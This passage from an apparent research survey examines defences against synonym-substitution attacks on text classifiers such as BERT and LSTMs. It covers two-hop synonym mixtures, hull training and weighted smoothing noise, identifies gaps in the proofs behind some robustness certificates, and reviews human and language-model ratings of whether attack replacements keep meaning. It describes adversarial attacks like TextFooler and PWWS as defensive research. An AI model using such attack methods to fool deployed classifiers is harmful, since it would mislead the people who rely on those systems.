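To limit this drawback, Zhou and colleagues gave each two-hop neighbour at most half the expected weight of a one-hop neighbour. Together, the two-hop neighbours can still outweigh the one-hop neighbours if there are enough of them. Suppose a word has eight one-hop neighbours and 40 two-hop neighbours, and the word itself counts as much as a one-hop neighbour. If each two-hop neighbour gets half the weight of a one-hop neighbour, the two-hop neighbours get 20/29, or 69%, of the total weight. If each gets a tenth, the ratio Zhou and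 colleagues used for film reviews, they get 4/13, or 31%.

Training also includes a search for difficult mixtures. From each random starting point, the program adjusts the mixture's weights in three steps to increase the classifier's error, and adds every mixture it finds to the training data. The search stays inside the two-hop hull, but it can raise the weight of a two-hop neighbour that started with very little.

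Zhou and colleagues used film reviews to test the effect of the two-hop words. The next table shows accuracy under a genetic attack without a language-model filter, with α fixed at 0.1.

| Weight of a two-hop word relative to a one-hop word | Unaltered reviews | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| no two-hop words | 86.1% | 30.4% |
| 0.02 | 86.2% | 68.2% |
| 0.1 | 86.2% | 75.4% |
| 0.5 | 84.8% | 76.4% |

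Leaving out the two-hop neighbours lowered accuracy under attack by 45 percentage points, more than any other change tested. Giving them even a very small weight restored most of the loss, probably because the search could then reach the two-hop words. Raising the ratio from 0.1 to 0.5 added one more point under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 1.4 points. With α at 1, the same increase lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 3.5 points and reduced accuracy under a second attack, so more two-hop noise does not always make the classifier more robust.

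The best ratio was 0.1 for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, but 0.5 for sorting news articles by subject and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Sentiment may need the lower ratio because drift can turn praise into criticism. But opposites also matter when comparing two sentences, so drift does not fully explain the difference.

The main comparison used three types of network. These are the results for the LSTM on film reviews, again without a language-model filter on the attack:

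| Training | Unaltered reviews | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial examples | 85.6% | 32.0% |
| Interval bounds | 76.8% | 64.3% |
| Random one-hop synonyms | 89.7% | 8.1% |
| Two-hop mixtures | 88.2% | 77.2% |

The fourth method is the closest to SAFER because it replaces words at random in both training and testing, then combines the answers. It uses only direct synonyms and failed badly. This fits the explanation that noise around a substituted word introduces words the classifier has not learned to handle. However, two-hop mixtures also benefited from the search for difficult examples, so the extra neighbours do not account for the whole gap between the last two rows.

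Zhou and colleagues tested this defence empirically, by running attacks on 1,000 reviews. It provides no certificate, so drift cannot make a guarantee false. Drift can still lower accuracy, and it may also teach the classifier to ignore real changes of meaning, as synonym training did in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues did not test for this second effect.

### A hull without the second hop

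The second hop is necessary only because the program also adds noise at test time. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on the hull of a word and its direct synonyms, then classified each text once, without noise. If an attacker changes "good" to "decent", the classifier receives the vector for "decent", which is already in the one-hop hull for "good".

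They chose the hull because it is the smallest convex region that contains all the substitutions, usually much smaller than the box used for interval bounds. Most points in the hull still match no word, so Dong and colleagues added a penalty during their search for difficult mixtures:

H = −Σ w log w

Here w is the weight of each word in the mixture. H is zero when one word has all the weight and highest when the weights are equal, so subtracting H from the search's objective favours mixtures close to a real word. On film reviews, the penalty raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 75.1% to 78.2% under the genetic attack, and from 61.6% to 75.7% under the other attack, which replaces the most influential words first.

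Their LSTM classified 76.7% of film reviews correctly under a genetic attack without a language-model filter, close to the 77.2% that Zhou and colleagues reported. On unaltered reviews, it scored 82.5%, compared with 88.2% for two-hop mixtures. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that one hop can give similar robustness if the classifier does not add noise at test time. The results do not show that leaving out the second hop improves accuracy on unaltered text.

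Dong and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost by merging all linked words, which Jia and colleagues had not done. A classifier with merged words was right on 71.3% of film reviews, whether or not they were under attack. Dong and colleagues attributed the loss to "mediators", the intermediate words that indirectly connect words with different meanings. Replacing words at random across a whole component should lose at least as much information as merging it. SAFER's clean accuracy was similar, at 67.54%, when K = 1,000 and many noise sets would cover most or all of a component. This comparison is only a rough check because the two experiments used different synonym lists.

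Like the two-hop method, this defence has no certificate. Synonym chains do not affect it, because its hull contains only listed substitutions.

### Noise that favours close synonyms

Another way to limit drift is to keep a long list of words but draw the distant ones less often. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, objected that SAFER gives all noise words the same probability. They argued that "excellent" should be more likely than "admirable" to replace "good", because its vector is closer to that of "good".

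Their program sorts a word's synonyms by similarity and multiplies the probability of choosing a word by e^(−ε) with each step down the list, where ε = 5/s and s is the length of the list. The last word is therefore about 150 times less likely than the original, whether the list has 50 words or 250. The average replacement is about a fifth of the way down the list, compared with halfway for uniform noise. A weighted list of 250 words therefore has about the same average position as a uniform list of 100.

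Zhang and colleagues call these words simply synonyms, but they used SAFER's synonym set and lists of 50, 100 and 250 words. Their method therefore needs only one ranked list and no chains, although lists this long may include words that SAFER reached through chains.

With BERT on film reviews, lengthening the list from 50 to 250 words lowered the weighted method's certified accuracy from 89.6% to 78.8%. For SAFER, Zhang and colleagues measured a fall from 86.4% to 75.8%. Weighting gave higher certified accuracy at both lengths but did not prevent the loss from longer lists. This is unsurprising, since the weighted noise also spreads out in proportion to the list's length.

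The certificates are hard to compare. SAFER's certificate allows every word to change to any of its direct synonyms. The certificate in *Text-CRS* has a radius, which limits the total number of steps an attacker may take down the lists. If the leading label has a vote share of p and the runner-up has r, the radius is the larger of these two values:

ln(p/r) / (2ε) and −ln(1 − p + r) / ε

For a list of 50 words, ε is 0.1. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the first formula gives a radius of 11 and the second gives 16. Within a radius of 16, an attacker could replace 16 words with their closest synonyms, or four words with their fourth-closest. Zhang and colleagues do not say which radius they use in their comparison with SAFER, and a small radius covers far fewer substitutions than SAFER's certificate.

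The whole radius can also be used on a single word. With a list of 250 words and the same vote shares, the radius is about 80, so the certificate would cover replacing "good" with any of its 80 closest words. If drift had brought "bad" into those 80, the certificate would cover changing "a good film" to "a bad film". Drift can affect both what the certificate covers and the classifier's accuracy here, because the same list supplies the noise and the substitutions. In SAFER, an opposite in the noise set cannot change what the certificate covers.

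### When the noise depends on the replaced word

A guarantee based on votes must account for how the noise changes when the attacker changes a word. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for texts and images. The rule compares the probability of every possible noisy input given the original with its probability given the attacked version. These ratios determine the strongest guarantee that the votes alone can support. In SAFER, the comparison is simple because each noisy text is either equally likely under both versions or possible under only one of them, so it is enough to know how much the two sets of possible noisy texts overlap.

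The radius formula in *Text-CRS* seems to need a stronger assumption. It treats a synonym's rank as a position on a line, so that replacing a word shifts the noise by a number of steps. But every word has its own ranked list. Even if "excellent" is first on the list for "good", the second word on the list for "excellent" need not be third on the list for "good". The theorem states no condition that would make the lists line up. If the program draws noise from the substituted word's own list, the formula could overstate the radius, and going from neighbours to neighbours of neighbours would then affect whether the guarantee holds.

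*CluCERT* has a similar problem. It builds its noise mainly from WordNet synonyms, with some nearby words from vector spaces and specialist word lists. The program hides randomly chosen words, replaces them with similar ones and asks a language model to classify the results. To reduce drift in meaning, it then groups the variants by meaning and counts only the classifications from the largest group. On short film reviews, this filtering raised the average number of word changes the certificate covered from 1.51 to 1.58.

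The proof compares a text with an altered version of it. If the program hides every word that differs between them, the proof treats the two filled-in texts as identical. That holds if the replacements depend only on the words still visible. But a WordNet synonym depends on the hidden word. The program would replace "good" with a synonym of "good" and "bad" with a synonym of "bad", so the filled-in texts could differ. The bound has no term for this difference, which SAFER's overlap measures.

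Two other steps weaken the guarantee. The bound applies to the votes before filtering, but the program certifies the votes after filtering, and the largest group may be different for the altered text. The bound also includes a factor for how often the answer changes when an altered word stays visible. The program cannot calculate this factor, so it uses the vote share of the leading label instead, assuming the two are roughly independent. With two labels and a vote share of 0.9, this allows the chance of leaving an altered word visible to reach 44%, while the conservative value of 1 would allow only 40%. In *CluCERT*, the choice of noise words can affect whether the guarantee is true, even if every replacement is a good synonym.

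Adding noise without using synonyms avoids the dependence on the hidden word. *CERT-ED* deletes each word with the same fixed probability, so no synonym chain can introduce an antonym.

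## How often a single substitution already changes the meaning

Any method that uses synonyms of synonyms starts from a list of direct synonyms, so errors in that list carry over to the second hop. Several groups have checked how often direct replacements preserve the meaning of a text. The results depend on where the replacements come from and what the judges are asked, but most replacements made by well-known attacks do not preserve the meaning.

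### Synonyms for the wrong sense

PWWS, a 2019 attack, takes its replacements from WordNet and pools the synonyms for all of a word's senses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here, "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "commend". But "recommend" can also mean to push for something, so the pool also includes "urge" and "advocate".

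Chiang and Lee sorted replacements into five groups:

- **Matched sense:** a WordNet synonym for the sense the word has in the text.
- **Mismatched sense:** a WordNet synonym for one of the word's other senses.
- **Word-form change:** a related form, such as "recommends" or "recommendation" for "recommend".
- **Antonym:** a word that WordNet lists as an opposite.
- **Other:** everything else.

The paper examines 4,140 short news texts in which PWWS fooled a BERT classifier by changing 26,600 words. About 20% of the replacements had a matched sense, 75% had a mismatched sense, and 4% were word-form changes. The paper's appendix sorts the same words slightly differently, with 16% matched, 73% mismatched, 4% word-form changes and 7% other. The matched share was 16% or 17% for three other classifiers.

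Two words linked in a graph built from synsets share a synset, so a single link involves no sense switch. But the context of a sentence fixes the sense of the original word, and the replacement may share only a different sense with it, so even the first replacement can switch senses.

The 20% is a rough estimate of how many replacements are acceptable. A program assigned each word's sense and may have made mistakes. WordNet also separates senses that are nearly the same, so a synonym from a neighbouring sense may still fit. But a synonym with the right sense may not go with the words around it, as Chiang and Lee acknowledged.

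### What the lists of neighbours contain

Many attacks take their replacements from word vectors or a language model instead of WordNet. For each word that the TextFooler attack had changed, Chiang and Lee generated 30 candidates with each of three methods. The first took the word's nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors. The second masked the word and used BERT to fill the gap. The third also used BERT to predict the word, but left it visible. The table converts their averages into shares of the 30 candidates.

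| Group | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched sense | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Mismatched sense | 3.4% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Word-form change | 5.2% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Antonym | 0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Other | 90.7% | 96.4% | 93.3% |

One text was a headline about a "Second Private Team" planning a human spaceflight, and TextFooler changed that phrase to "Second Privy Remit". The counter-fitted neighbours of "team" included "squad" and "group", but also "equipment", "computer", "appliance" and "chore". Translation may explain some of these, since the Spanish word *equipo* can mean "team" or "equipment", and the list also contained the Spanish word "grupo". The neighbours of "private" included "soldier", which fits only the military rank, and those of "sets" included "game" and "gambling".

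BERT's candidates have a different problem, which is that they can fit the context without matching the original word's meaning. When "team" was hidden, the candidates included "helicopter", "charity" and "investor", which could all appear in a headline about private spaceflight.

Chiang and Lee considered most of the "other" words invalid, but did not ask people to rate them. WordNet's narrow synsets leave out many reasonable replacements, and other reference lists have similar gaps. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) examined cases in which none of a program's top three suggestions was in the reference list, and found that many of these suggestions still suited the context. In one example, 90.9% of the people surveyed preferred the program's suggestions to the listed answer. *Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking* (2025) also concluded that a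 replacement isn't wrong just because it differs from the annotators' choice. The number of "other" words is therefore only an upper limit on the number of unrelated words.

The lists of 30 are also much longer than the sets of up to eight neighbours that Jia and colleagues used. The nearest eight words probably include a higher share of synonyms, but Chiang and Lee did not report figures for lists that short.

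### What similarity filters let through

Attacks usually filter candidate replacements by similarity. Chiang and Lee tested how well the similarity of counter-fitted vectors separates matched-sense synonyms from each of the other kinds of replacement. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

| Matched-sense synonyms compared with | Score |
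|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Mismatched-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Word-form changes | 0.433 |

The filter works well against listed antonyms, which counter-fitting is designed to push apart. It detects wrong senses little better than guessing, because each word has one vector for all its senses. The score for word forms is below 0.5 because "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. A stricter limit therefore removes synonyms before word forms.

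Filters that compare whole sentences have trouble detecting even antonyms. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in each news text and measured the change with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Replacing ten words with random common words still left the similarity at roughly 0.8 or higher. Attacks often accept any text that scores above about 0.85, and some use a lower threshold. Two other encoders, trained to judge sentence similarity, were better at separating antonyms from synonyms, but still could not reliably detect synonyms for the wrong sense of a word.

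### What people say about the replacements

For *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues had ten people compare each original text with its altered version and rate their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, both below the minimum of 4 they proposed.

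These ratings are less favourable than those Alzantot and colleagues collected, partly because they asked a different question, namely how similar the texts were. Two long texts that share most of their words look similar even if the changed words reverse the meaning.

A single substitution sometimes replaced a word with its near-opposite. TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". "Hardly" and "just" are close in meaning in "I had hardly arrived" and "I had just arrived", so the first replacement seems to rely on a different sense of "hardly".

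Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to set stricter minimum cosine similarities of 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, and they added a grammar checker. The average rating rose to about 4, but TextFooler's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points on five datasets. When they removed only the minimum for words, the success rate rose back to 53% to 87%, so most of the attack's success depended on words that the stricter minimum excluded.

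The substitution sets used for certificates are looser than this. Their usual distance limit of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875 if it is a Euclidean distance, or 0.75 if it is a squared Euclidean distance. Morris and colleagues give 0.75 for the genetic attack, which matches the squared distance.

On news texts, the stricter attack also rarely used matched-sense synonyms. According to Chiang and Lee, these made up only 4% of its replacements, while 43% were word-form changes, such as "voted" for "vote". Word-form changes usually keep the meaning but break the grammar. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the grammar checker found only 0.97 errors per text.

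Morris and colleagues rated whole texts, which usually contain several replacements. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, by Hauser, Meng and colleagues, reports ratings for single replacements. For each of four attacks, people rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 in a window of 11 words. They used a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant that they "somewhat agree" that the replacement preserves the meaning.

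| Attack | Source of replacements | Rated above 5, words alone | Rated above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | BERT | 0% | 3% |

PWWS did worse in context, as we would expect if many of its synonyms belong to the wrong sense. BAE had the lowest scores even though it requires high sentence similarity, which agrees with Chiang and Lee's finding that sentence filters miss invalid replacements.

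These figures describe replacements chosen by attacks, which keep the words that fool the classifier. Hauser and colleagues noted that all four attacks tended to choose words with low similarity to the original. A synonym picked at random from the same lists might be acceptable more often. Hauser and colleagues also objected that a limit of 0.9 on word similarity would exclude many replacements that people had accepted.

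### Audits that use language models

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as judges. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, asked ChatGPT and three English teachers to rate from 1 to 5 how well the same altered news titles preserved the original meaning. The set contained 100 titles for each of three attacks.

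| Attack | Teachers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.02 | 3.71 |

Both the teachers' and ChatGPT's ratings ranked BAE best at preserving meaning, but ChatGPT's were more lenient for all three attacks. This order differs from the one Hauser and colleagues found, possibly because BAE changes fewer words per text, which would help it when people rate whole titles.

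Other studies have found similar leniency in language models. In *YESciEval* (2025), a small Llama model gave overly high scores to deliberately damaged answers to scientific questions. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o's ratings of paraphrases were usually close to the human average, but its ranking of them matched the human ranking only moderately, with a correlation of 0.447. All these judges are older models, so current ones may be stricter.

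Language models can also write the replacements. In *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o made small changes to sentences, and up to four people checked each result. They accepted 75% of the changes to single concepts as correct and fluent. Those changes included broader and narrower terms, idioms and invented words as well as synonyms, so the figure isn't a success rate for synonyms alone. The paper gives "doubt" for "suspect" as an example of a synonym. The two words are close in meaning in "I suspect his motives" but nearly opposite in "I suspect he is right".

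Recent checks often don't require a rewrite to keep the same meaning. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written text, reports that at least 92% of its rewrites were "fluent and topically faithful", based on 300 pairs checked by three people. A rewrite that turned praise for a film into criticism could pass that test. *LBA* (2026), which presents a new attack, defines high-quality altered texts as fluent, similar to the original and little changed, much as earlier attacks did. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) still uses random WordNet synonyms to imitate light editing. Unless a program first identifies the right sense of each word, this method has the same problem as PWWS.

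### Keeping the label without keeping the meaning

A certificate guarantees only that a classifier's label will stay the same when the meaning may not, so it can be useful even if the words in the substitution sets are not synonyms. "Second Privy Remit" is nonsense, but a reader of the whole article would probably still file the article under science and technology. Similarly, a film review can lose many details and still be favourable.

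In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people film and business reviews, each up to 50 words long, altered by nine attacks. Participants saw some of the altered reviews without the originals and judged whether they were positive or negative. They compared others with the originals and rated whether the meaning had survived, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). The table shows seven of the attacks.

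| Attack | Sentiment label kept | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Improved Genetic Algorithm | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov and colleagues | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack, Jia and colleagues' version | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 |

People gave the expected label to 88.8% of the unaltered reviews, and the rates for the first four attacks in the table were not significantly lower. Yet these attacks all had average scores for meaning below 3 ("almost"). Dyrmishi and colleagues noted that attacks that preserved more of the meaning also tended to keep the label. The three with the highest scores for meaning all kept it in more than 84% of cases. But the attack by Kuleshov and colleagues had the same score for meaning as PWWS and kept the label 12 percentage points more often, so people can still give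 the expected label when much of the meaning is lost.

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova and colleagues added negation to sentences from film reviews, and the correct sentiment label changed in only 53% of cases. Some of the negations were partial or double, such as "seldom afraid" or "not unafraid", so not every sentence reversed its meaning. Even so, sentiment often stays the same when the facts a sentence states change substantially.

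The argument that labels survive substitution is limited by Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that, across all nine attacks, only 71.9% of altered reviews kept the expected label. If a substitution set for "beautifully" contained "terribly", a certificate for a sentence praising "beautifully articulated portrayals" would prove that the classifier predicts the same label with either word. This mistake would count as robustness in the test results.

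A certificate covers every allowed replacement, so a few bad ones matter even if replacements preserve meaning on average. Suppose that only 1% of the listed replacements change the correct label. A review with 100 replaceable words and four replacements for each would still have about four single substitutions that change its label. A certificate for such a review could therefore easily cover some texts whose correct label is the opposite.

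The argument is weakest for tasks where a single word can determine the answer. Replacing "less" with "more" in an instruction reverses the request but leaves the topic unchanged. One word can also determine whether two questions are duplicates or whether one sentence contradicts another.

### From one hop to two

If one substitution preserves the meaning with probability v, and errors in successive substitutions are independent, two substitutions in a row both preserve it with probability v². The following illustration assumes that every word has eight neighbours and no word appears twice, so 64 words are two substitutions away. The first two rates are Hauser and colleagues' in-context results for PWWS and TextFooler, and the other two are invented.

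| Valid at one hop | Valid at two hops | Valid one-hop words, out of 8 | Valid two-hop words, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.7% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 24% | 5.8% | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 25% | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 90% | 81% | 7.2 | 51.8 |

The value of a second hop depends heavily on the quality of the first. If 24% of substitutions keep the meaning, the second hop adds 64 words to the list, and about 60 of them are wrong. At 90%, it adds far more good words than bad ones.

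Hauser and colleagues applied the same multiplication to replacements at different positions in a text. They counted an attack as valid only if every replacement was valid, and estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks were invalid. They acknowledged that replacements affect one another, but argued that the true share of valid attacks was probably lower still, partly because people are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes.

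Errors on successive hops are probably not independent, and it is unclear whether this raises or lowers the share of substitutions that are still valid after two hops. Valid substitutions may be concentrated among certain words, which would raise it. If half of all words had a validity rate of 40%, the other half had 8%, and words linked only to words in their own half, the average would be 24% at one hop and 8.3% at two, compared with 5.8% if errors were independent. Gradual drift lowers the share, because two acceptable steps, such as "good" to "decent" and "decent" to "passable", can add up to an unacceptable one.

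Multiplying the one-hop rate by itself does not work for matched senses in WordNet. All matched-sense synonyms share a synset with the original word, so none of them is two hops away. Multiplying would give 4% at two hops from 20% at one, but the true figure is zero. A reader might still accept some two-hop words.

We found no study that rated replacements by their number of hops. The closest evidence is an indirect comparison of two attacks. The Improved Genetic Algorithm can replace the same word repeatedly, while Jia and colleagues' version of the genetic attack cannot. In a survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the Improved Genetic Algorithm scored slightly lower on meaning but slightly higher on keeping the label. They did not report how many words it had replaced more than once, and the two attacks also differ in other ways.

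In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang and colleagues found that synonym swaps preserved sentiment less often in sentences that already had other changes, but those changes were usually to different words. A direct test of synonym chains would randomly pick words one, two and three hops from the original word in a synonym graph, put each into the original sentence, and ask people separately whether the sentence kept its meaning and whether it kept its label. Random selection would avoid the bias of adversarial attacks, which favour words that fool a classifier.
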